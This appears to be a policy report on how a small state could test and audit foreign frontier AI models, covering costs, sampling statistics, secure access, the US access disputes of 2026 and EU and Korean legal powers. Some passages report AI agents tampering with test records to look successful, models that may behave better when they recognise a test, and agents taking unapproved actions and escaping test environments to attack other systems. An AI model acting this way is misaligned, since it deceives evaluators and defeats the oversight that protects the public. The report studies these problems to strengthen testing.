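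The agents' instructions set a task and specified that certain methods would fail it, so the test was easy to recognise. The agents were also trying to look more successful than they were, whereas a model in a safety test would have reason to look less capable or better behaved. The 7% is therefore the share of agents that tampered with the record of a test, not a measure of how often models hide an ability or recognise a test that looks like ordinary use.

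The possible effect on a safety test is easy to calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test. The rate that testers see is the true rate multiplied by the share of tests that the model fails to recognise:

- If it recognises half the tests, they will measure 2.5% (0.05 × 0.5).
- If it recognises 90% of them, they will measure 0.5% (0.05 × 0.1).

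The testers cannot correct their figure unless they know how often the model recognises a test. Reasoning traces help, because a model sometimes writes that it thinks someone is testing it. The testers can count those cases and compare how the model behaves in them with how it behaves in the others. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so the count is a minimum.

Velland has an advantage here because real calls to its advice line don't look like tests. With the callers' permission, nurses could review a random sample of real conversations each week and compare the rate of dangerous answers with the rate in their prepared tests. If the real rate were much higher, the model might be detecting the tests, or the test questions might be too easy. Either way, the ministry would know not to rely on the tests. This would not work for rare and catastrophic risks, since nobody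 should wait for a real attempt to build a weapon to compare with the test.

### How testers can narrow the gap

Testers can check their own competence before they trust a clean result. Velland's team could begin with an open-weight model that another institute has already tested. Suppose that institute got the model through 20 steps of a simulated attack and Velland's team got it through only eight. Since the model and the simulation would be the same, the difference would come from how Velland's team ran the test. The team could also ask the developer for its best score and the prompts used to get it. If the developer scored higher, Velland's result would understate what the model can do.

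The main response to the problem of closed models is the secure access facility, a room or computer system controlled by the developer or a trusted third party. Testers use the model or read records there, and take away only what both sides have agreed. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of a team see the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. If material is too sensitive even for that, they suggest that an AI system could analyse it and pass on a summary, although METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason for caution.

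Hurel and colleagues explain that developers want such controls because a tester with deep access could steal the model, learn enough to copy its abilities, tamper with it, or leave behind a login that a spy later uses. They recommend giving each tester only the access the work requires, for a limited time. These rules are sensible, but Google funded their project, and they considered only private companies and researchers who test closed models. A foreign government's testers may face more suspicion, because the developer's own government could see them as a security risk.

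A secure facility also gives the developer control over what leaves it. METR's visits to OpenAI were close to this arrangement. METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30. METR paraphrased others, labeled them as such, and put a statement about redactions at the front of the report. Any tester working under similar terms should insist on the right to say that the developer removed something important, even if it cannot say what.

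Testers who cannot repeat a developer's work can at least check whether the developer's evidence is complete. METR picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the action behind each one in its transcripts. It concluded that the agents in its files were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Velland could check a developer's safety tests the same way, by taking a random sample of entries from the company's computer logs and asking for the test report that belongs to each. To hide a bad result, the developer would then have to falsify the logs as well as the reports.

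None of this helps if the developer falsifies both sets, which no audit can yet rule out.

### Which claims an outsider can support

A country that publishes an assessment has to choose its wording to fit its access. With enough skill, outside testers could now defend statements like these:

| Statement | Access the testers need |
|---|---|
| "In June, the model gave a dangerous answer to nine of our 600 questions in Vellish." | The public product |
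| "From a foothold inside, the model can take over a hardened network that nobody is watching." | A version without safeguards |
| "The safeguards blocked most of the harmful tasks that we know the model can do." | Versions with and without safeguards |
| "The model knew it was breaking its instructions." | Reasoning traces, and some knowledge of how the developer trained the model |
| "We removed the model's refusals with 200 training examples." | Fine-tuning or the weights |
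| "The developer ran the weapons tests that it described, on the version it released." | The developer's records |

The first five claims describe what the testers saw happen, but the last assumes the records were kept honestly, so it is only as reliable as the checks on those records.

No outsider can currently prove that a frontier model is unable to do something dangerous, or that it contains no hidden trigger. Developers can't either, even with full access to their own models. An American regulator with every legal power would face the same difficulty, so this is not a reason to prefer its verdict to a foreign assessor's. The American regulator's advantage is that it could have the power to demand the developer's records.

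A country that imports AI models can still usefully report what a model seems unable to do, provided it describes how hard its testers tried. A hospital's security staff can judge a statement such as "The model did not take over the network in 12 runs of 48 hours each, using the developer's best prompts." After a ten-hour test of GPT-6 Astra, the broader claim that "the model cannot take over a network" would have sounded just as reasonable but been wrong.

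## How much staff, money and testing an assessment takes

A skilled tester with the right access can support many claims about a foreign model. But if only the richest states can pay for skilled testers, the others will have to rely on someone else's assessments.

### What the institutes have to spend

DSIT (2025) planned to give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to continue its current work. The government added £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* gives the Australian and Canadian budgets but doesn't specify which country's dollars the Canadian figure is in. The EU's staff numbers come from a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s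 AI Office*.

| Institute | Money | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m in 2025/26, then £60m a year, plus the £120m announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | Priority access to more than £1.5bn of public computing |
| EU AI Office | – | Over 140, including more than 40 in the AI safety unit | – |
| Canada | $50m over five years | – | – |
| Australia | A$29.9m over four years, with A$3.5m in the first | – | – |
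| Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India | – | – | – |

A dash means this comparison lacks the figure, which may well be public. For Velland, the most important missing figure is Singapore's, because Velland is closer in size to Singapore than to Britain.

Britain spends £60 million a year, or only about 87p for each of its roughly 69 million people. At that rate, Velland, with 1.5 million people, would spend about £1.3 million. Britain spends up to £600,000 per member of technical staff, including grants, computing and everyone else's salaries, so Velland's budget would pay for two testers. Some costs, such as building a simulated company network, are the same whatever the size of the country.

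Australians have argued about whether their institute has enough money. Its budget averages about A$7.5 million a year, a sixteenth of the figure Dudley-Nicholson gives for the British institute. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, who announced the money, told senators that the institute would get stronger over time. Failure First cites a survey of 139 AI safety professionals, 77% of whom recommended an operating budget of at least A$25 million. People tend to want more money spent on their own field, but they also know what the work involves. The Australian MP Kate Chaney argues in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that the country could easily afford up to A$100 million a year.

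Even the EU may be short of people. Its two units that enforce the AI Act had 71 staff in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Velland would need far fewer, because those staff would have to investigate companies and enforce the law as well as test models.

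### Keeping up with new releases

According to AISI, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, its Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June. After GPT-5.5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is seven models in about ten months, or one every six weeks, not counting those from Google, Meta and most Chinese developers. At that rate, about 14 more models would come out during a review like EASA's second look at the 737 MAX, which took 20 experts 20 months.

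AISI has roughly kept pace with new model releases. It has tested more than 30 models, about one a month since it opened, according to DSIT (2026). CEPA reports that it published its evaluation of Mythos within a week. It already had simulated networks and earlier models' scores for comparison. A team that had to build its tests after each release would be much slower.

Velland can ignore most new models. If its public services use models from two developers, and each replaces its model every three months, Velland would have to review eight models a year, with about six weeks for each.

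### Why some tests are expensive to run

The cost of running a test depends largely on how long the model works. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. According to the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take a week.

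Suppose a developer charges $2 per million tokens, and Velland runs 100 hacking tasks ten times each. The whole test costs at most $5,000 if Velland stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, and up to $100,000 if it allows 50 million per attempt.

A cheap test with a low token limit could badly understate what a model can do. AISI measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete 80% of the time. When it raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest tasks one recent model could complete at that rate rose from those that take a person about 40 minutes to those that take about four hours. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so a tester who never raises the limit will probably miss more with each generation. AISI is developing ways to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, which would help small teams a great deal.

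Testing a model on medical questions costs much less. On HealthBench, a set of health-care tests, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code it has written. Velland can therefore learn a lot about its advice line for a few thousand dollars, but it should distrust an equally cheap hacking test that finds no danger.

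Developers sometimes offer free use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are providing up to £200 million in credits to support a new British laboratory for detecting biological threats, according to HM Treasury. A tester who accepted such an offer would save money but have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Looking for a rare failure

Suppose the advice line gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 calls. At 2,000 calls a day, that means one dangerous answer every five days. To find out how many test calls would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, Velland can start with the chance that a single call goes well, which is 0.9999. The chance that *n* calls all go well is 0.9999ⁿ, and this has to fall to 5%:

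0.9999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So Velland needs about 30,000 test calls. Dividing three by the failure rate gives nearly the same number. If a nurse takes two minutes to check each answer, checking them all takes 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work.

This assumes that the calls are independent, that they resemble real ones, and that the nurses recognise every dangerous answer. Real tests often don't meet these assumptions, and then Velland needs more calls. If it writes 300 questions and has software reword each one 100 times, it has 30,000 calls but may learn little more than it would from 300. If the nurses notice only half the dangerous answers, Velland needs about 60,000 calls. The calculation also doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because criminals actively look for ways to make the model fail.

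Local knowledge can greatly reduce the number of test calls needed. Suppose all the dangerous answers come in the 1% of calls about medicines with similar names. The failure rate within those calls would be one in 100, so about 300 test calls would be enough. The nurses would have to guess correctly which calls were risky, but they are more likely to do so than an engineer in California.

### Checking the developer's evidence instead

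Velland could check a developer's safety report by random sampling, the same method that could expose a careless authority. If the report makes several hundred checkable claims and 10% of them are wrong, checking 20 at random gives Velland about an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰).

| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance that 20 checks find an error | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
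|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 |
| 5% | 64% | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 |

For this to work, Velland must choose the claims itself and be able to tell when one is wrong. If it recognised only half the wrong claims it checked, its chance of finding at least one would fall from 88% to 64%. The calculation also treats every claim as equally important. If a report makes 200 claims and the only false one is vital, a random sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. Velland should therefore check every claim that its decision depends on, and sample the rest.

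Twenty checks cannot replace 30,000 test calls, because the checks measure the developer's accuracy, not how often the model fails. Suppose the developer reports no dangerous answers in 30,000 test calls, but its graders overlooked three. If Velland's nurses regrade 300 answers chosen at random, they have only about a 3% chance of picking one of those three. If the graders had instead got 1% of all the answers wrong, the nurses would have about a 95% chance of noticing.

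Auditing is still the better use of a small budget. Developers already run far more tests than Velland could pay for. The nurses could regrade those 300 answers in ten hours, and if they found careless grading, Velland would have good reason to stop relying on the report, even if it hadn't found every other mistake.

### What makes the work cheaper

Velland's engineers could use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, instead of building their own system for sending tasks to a model and recording what it does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Inspect could significantly lower costs for new testing firms if it became the standard tool, which would require continued government support. Velland would still have to write its own questions in Vellish.

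Automated grading could save even more. If an AI grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, 30,000 calls produce about 300 false alarms. The nurses can check those in ten hours, instead of spending 1,000 hours checking all the answers. But the grader must also catch the dangerous answers, and the AI graders in the international network's joint tests were usually too lenient. Velland would have to compare the grader's marks with the nurses' before relying on it. The AI Security Institute has published a statistical method for assessing AI graders during the experiment that uses them.

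A small team can also specialise. If Velland tests only medical advice, it can reuse most of its questions and keep the same experts for every new model. Even large institutes buy some expertise from outside. Britain has sought an outside partner for tests of hacking and autonomy, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) describes a European tender for help with the most serious risks from general-purpose models.

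New models can get worse at things their predecessors did well. AISI found this on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. Reviewing only the changes a developer reports would save time, but it could miss new failures in other areas. Velland should rerun all its automated tests on each new version, since this is cheap, and save its experts' time for the changes.

### What stays expensive

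Even with free software, a country needs specialists to work out which tests are missing and whether a strange result matters. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists ten kinds of technology specialist the office wants to hire, including experts in AI security, auditing, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Velland faces many of the same risks but has far fewer people to hire from.

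Such people are hard to recruit even for large institutions. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. By August 2026 it had appointed an Oxford professor as chief scientific adviser. The new European posts come with one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years, which may put off a specialist with a permanent job. Britain's AISI has done better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it attracted top technical people despite paying less than private companies, so interesting work can partly make up for a lower salary. A small institute might struggle to offer the same variety of work.

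A country may be unable to buy classified knowledge at any price. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that some national-security tests may be open only to government bodies with permission to handle sensitive information. An ally might tell Velland what it concluded from such a test, but Velland could not hire a contractor to repeat it.

Tests of dangerous abilities also need secure computers and people to monitor the tests. In July 2026, AI agents took unapproved actions during a hacking test run by the AI Security Institute. The institute found out only after its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to its *Incident Report*. A country with only a handful of testers should probably not run such tests.

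### A minimum programme for a small state

The programme below is this report's inference from these costs, not an official standard, and its salaries and prices are assumptions. It is meant for a country of Velland's size that wants to check the models its public services use.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Seven full-time staff at £120,000 each, including overheads: three engineers, a statistician, a security specialist, a lawyer and a manager | £840,000 |
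| Part-time nurses and other native speakers | £60,000 |
| Paid use of models | £100,000 |
| Outside specialists, hired when needed | £200,000 |
| Total | £1.2 million |

This comes to 80p per resident, slightly less than Britain spends. For each new version of a model that public services use, the team would have three weeks to do the following:

1. Run every stored test again, including the old ones, and have nurses check a sample of the automated grades.
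2. Read the developer's safety report and list of changes. Check every claim that the ministry's decision depends on, then 20 others chosen at random.
3. Ask the nurses to spend several days on the questions they think the model is most likely to get wrong.
4. Publish the results, with the number of attempts, the grader's error rate and a list of the risks that nobody in Velland tested.

Eight reviews a year would take 24 weeks. The team could spend the rest of the year writing new questions, joining other countries' tests, and reproducing some of their published results on open-weight models. It would not build simulated networks, test for weapons risks or remove a model's safeguards. In those areas it would use other institutes' findings and pay a specialist to explain what the findings left out.

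The programme is weakest where it depends on one person. If the security specialist resigns, Velland can't properly judge a foreign finding about hacking until it hires a replacement. It could reduce this risk by borrowing staff from a larger institute. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests this as a way to help countries with less technical capacity.

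## Whether an importing state can obtain access and act on its findings

Velland could hire all seven people in that programme and still have nothing to test, because the developer might refuse access or its government might forbid it. If the team did find a serious fault, Velland would then have to persuade the developer to fix it or do without the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded body of its kind, according to a Bloomberg description that Stan cites, yet in 2026 Britain learned how far its access depended on American consent.

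### The American directive of June 2026

AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, but the leading developers had usually given it access. In the weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, AISI, the American government and several private firms tried to get round the model's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it for cyber defence.

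On 12 June, Anthropic received the export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic published the terms, and an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

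The two sides disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same code, including some of its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models. Anthropic was defending its own product, so its account is not neutral, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test on Kimi.

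Britain asked for an exemption and didn't get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cited a Telegraph source who said there was "zero chance" of special treatment. The US government first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions in the United States, according to a source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Britain regained access to Fable 5 no sooner than other countries, despite its alliance with the United States and its work on the model's safeguards.

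Importing states also learned very little about safety from the directive. If a home regulator suspended a model, Velland would want to know whether its own advice line was in danger. In June the only detailed account came from the developer, which thought the directive was a mistake.

Greenberg Traurig points out that some software adopts the newest model automatically, so a company could have been using Fable 5 without anyone choosing it. Velland's ministry should therefore know which model answers its callers. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so a ministry that had already tested one as a fallback could have kept its advice line running.

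### Britain's testers and the White House

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" while the company worked with the American government to expand access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access, according to Stan.

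AISI's lack of access is therefore well established, but the reason for it is not. Anthropic has not said whether it chose to withhold access or was instructed to. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. In public, the Cabinet Office was more positive, telling ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release the previous week (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

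On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had requested that American agencies test Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models before AISI did. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly names the affected models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. AISI can test the public version of a model like any other customer once it is on sale in Britain, but the request threatened AISI's chance to find faults before launch and its use of versions without safeguards.

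An American official told Politico that the policy for every new frontier model had been to test it in the United States first. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but American agencies may have tested it earlier, so the official could be right. Nobody has published the request, so outsiders don't know how long AISI was supposed to wait or what would have happened to a company that ignored it.

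The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to The Straits Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the start of September.

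Later events support the report of a reversal. By November, AISI was testing Anthropic's models again. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's safety report on its November models, lists a section on AISI's testing in its contents. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The Next Web had suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. It was not, since Anthropic reportedly withheld the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, from AISI as well.

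Observers drew different conclusions from the episode. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in The Next Web, called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious" because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than the American testing centre.

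Both may be right. AISI's skill gives Washington a reason to let it test models, since finding a fault before launch helps Americans avoid it too. But that reason weakens when American officials care more about who sees a model first. Apart from its nurses and its language, Velland has much less to offer.

Access limits also affected people other than foreign testers. In June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the authorities details of the few partners who could use it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration in July as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When the June controls ended, Anthropic promised the American government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in national security, along with staff and computing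 power to support testing. Anthropic made no similar promise to other governments in that announcement.

### What legal powers add

A law making testing a condition of sale could help Britain deal with a developer that doesn't want to cooperate. TLT (2026) reported in August that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had hinted at legislation. Business Quarter reported that by December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

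The European Union already has such a law. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's comparison, considers the EU's measures the most comprehensive. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can deal with a foreign frontier model in these steps:

1. **Identify the model.** The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate other models because of what they can do.
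2. **Find someone to answer for it.** A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documents and deals with the authorities.
3. **Demand documents.** The Commission's request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
4. **Evaluate the model.** The Commission can do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
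5. **Require changes or restrict the model.** The Commission can tell the developer to comply with the law or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
6. **Fine the developer.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion.

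A developer that refuses access in the fourth step can face the fine in the sixth. Because the Commission does this work for the whole bloc, Estonia and Malta benefit from powers they could hardly enforce alone.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission would still have to take several steps before imposing a restriction or a fine.

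Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the exemption might well cover them.

The Commission could reply that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, and that the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to manage risks from development as well as use. It could also point out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that argument is weaker. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody meant the agents to attack Hugging Face. If the lawyers are right, the Commission cannot use these powers until a model goes on sale, even if its developer's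 tests have already harmed outsiders.

Because of the market requirement, the Commission also has little basis for demanding to test a model that its developer never offers in the EU. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web cites.

The EU's powers would also be of limited use against another American directive like the one in June. If Washington barred foreigners from a model and the Commission demanded access to it, the developer could not obey both. It would probably withdraw the model from Europe, since it cannot move its engineers and computers out of reach of American law.

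South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, relies more on documents that companies submit. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if its worldwide revenue reaches 1 trillion won, its AI revenue reaches 10 billion won, or it has a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the company's safety results to the science ministry. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the company as having broken them.

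| | Documents | The model itself | Power to intervene | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary | Voluntary | None | None |
| European Commission | Can demand them | Can demand access | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's science ministry | Can demand them and inspect premises if it suspects a breach | No express power to test it | Can order a company to stop or correct a breach | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

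The Korean fine is unlikely to deter OpenAI. A company with a turnover of €40 billion takes in the maximum fine in about 15 seconds, and the ministry promised at least a year's grace before imposing any. But the domestic representative gives Korean officials a named person who must answer their letters, and Velland could copy that at little expense. It would need a lower user threshold. South Korea's is a million people, about 2% of its population, and 2% of Velland's population is 30,000.

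### Open weights as a source of access

If Velland downloads an open-weight model, neither Washington nor Beijing can take the copy away by directive. Its team can test the same version for as long as it likes and remove any safeguards it chooses, and no developer can restrict what it publishes. Brookings recommends that middle powers maintain open-weight models as a fallback in case they lose access to closed ones. The fallback might be quite good, since the best open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on AISI's cyber tests.

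Velland would still need somewhere to run the model. If it rented foreign computers, their owner or the owner's government could cut off the service. Velland could keep a copy it had downloaded, but that model would become outdated, and Velland cannot count on getting the next version because a developer can publish one model's weights and withhold its successor's.

When testers find a dangerous flaw, it is harder to fix in an open-weight model than in a closed one. The developer of a closed model can fix it on its own servers for every customer at once, as OpenAI did within a day for the fault in ChatGPT Agent. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but each user has to install it, and criminals who want to exploit the flaw will keep using the old version.

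Governments can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded either. The European Commission could order the developer to withdraw the model, and hosting sites might remove it, but anyone with a copy could keep using it and pass it on. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, the June directive cut foreigners off from the more closely supervised model while they could still use one that nobody could switch off.

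For an open-weight model, an importing state therefore has to act through the model's users. Velland can warn the public and forbid its hospitals to run a faulty version, and its banks can prepare for attacks that the model makes easier. Early testing is most valuable just before the developer publishes the weights, because no one can keep a fault from spreading afterward.

### What happened when Italy refused

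On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected, among other things, that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded within a month by explaining its practices more fully, letting people across Europe object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

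Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. Temporarily losing the Italian market had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT long before the fine.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries after Italy banned ChatGPT. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. More people also used tools that disguise their location, so a country that blocks a popular service should expect many people to get around the block.

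In January 2025 the same authority asked DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. The companies behind the chatbot, by contrast, replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, so the authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. A year later, however, Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after DeepSeek agreed to warn Italian users more clearly that its answers could be wrong.

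South Korea got a quicker result from the same company. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request, appointed a local representative and changed its privacy policy. Downloads resumed in late April. South Korea has fewer people than Italy, so market size cannot explain the difference. DeepSeek may have cooperated because the Korean regulator let existing users keep using the app and made clear how downloads could resume, though the company has not explained its reasons.

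These cases are only partly encouraging for Velland. All of them concerned privacy or warnings to users, so the company could satisfy the regulator with notices, forms and settings. A fault in the model itself might take months to repair. Italy also has 59 million people and belongs to the EU, so OpenAI had reason to think other European regulators would copy its decisions.

### Whether a small country's refusal is believable

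A threat to refuse a model works only if the developer believes that Velland would be better off without it. Suppose the advice line takes 2,000 calls a day, and the old model gives two dangerous answers a day. The new model would give one every five days if it is as good as its developer reports, but 20 a day if the nurses are right about the cause of something odd they have noticed.

If *p* is the chance that the nurses are right, the new model would give 20*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) dangerous answers a day on average. This equals the old model's two a day when *p* is about 9%. If the ministry thinks the chance of a fault is higher than that, it should refuse the new model, and the developer has reason to take the refusal seriously.

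The decision depends heavily on how good the fallback is. If the old model gave ten dangerous answers a day, Velland should refuse the new one only if the chance of a fault were above about 49%. A ministry with no good alternative might have to accept a model it strongly distrusts, and the developer would know this.

Leaving the market must also cost the developer more than cooperating. Suppose 100,000 people in Velland pay $20 a month for the developer's model. That is $24 million a year in revenue, and if half of it is profit, leaving would cost the developer $12 million a year. If giving Velland's testers two weeks of early access would cost $500,000, the developer should agree.

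But the developer might worry that 100 countries would then ask for the same thing. Separate tests for all of them would cost $50 million, more than it earns in Velland, so it might refuse Velland to discourage the others. Ten countries of Velland's size could remove that worry by asking together for one shared test. That test would cost the developer $500,000, compared with the $120 million in annual profit it makes from the ten countries.

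A joint request might annoy Washington. Brookings expects that the United States could respond to a collective effort by middle powers by placing conditions on advanced chips or cloud contracts. It also describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that would tell countries in an American-led supply-chain initiative not to join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. These warnings concern efforts to build independent AI capacity, which is more ambitious than a safety test, but the threats against Canada over Gulfstream's jets show that the current administration is willing to link certification to trade.

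Larger importers have some protection because American companies need their goods too. Europe, Japan and South Korea, unlike Velland, supply chip-making machines, materials and memory, although Brookings advises against using these goods to apply pressure.

Velland's refusals are therefore most believable when they are small. If the ministry bars a model from discussing doses until the developer corrects a fault, callers can still use it for everything else, and Velland can keep the restriction in place for months. A national ban would be far more disruptive, and people could evade it by disguising their connections. Large refusals are easier in an emergency because the public can see why they are necessary, as the groundings of the 737 MAX in 2019 showed.

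### What would show that access is dependable

In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. The reversal in October restored early testing but did not settle the terms, since neither government published any.

AISI's access to the two November launches is only weak evidence that its access will last. If AISI had a one-in-four chance of losing access at each launch, it would still have about a 56% chance of keeping access at both (0.75²). The chance of an unbroken run would fall below 5% only after 11 launches. At one important release every six weeks, the other nine would take just over a year. Even then, officials might have allowed access only because they didn't care about those models. Governments are most likely to withhold access when a model has a new and dangerous ability, which is when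 foreign testers most need it.

A written commitment from the US government would give an importing state more assurance of access than a series of ordinary launches. The government could exempt named foreign testing bodies from future export controls on AI models, so that AISI could continue its work even if the public lost access. It could also agree to finish its own tests within a fixed time and then let allies start theirs. Developers could promise notice before they withdraw a model, but that would not bind their government.

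Velland should also watch whether a foreign tester keeps its access after publishing findings that embarrass a developer. If the tester gets the next model on the same terms, its access probably doesn't depend on pleasing the developer.

The hardest test of legal powers could come if the European Commission demanded to evaluate a model on sale in Europe and the White House objected. If the developer gave European evaluators access anyway, other countries would have good reason to write similar laws. If it withdrew the model, those countries would know that even a market of about 450 million people cannot guarantee access, and that they need a fallback they have already tested.
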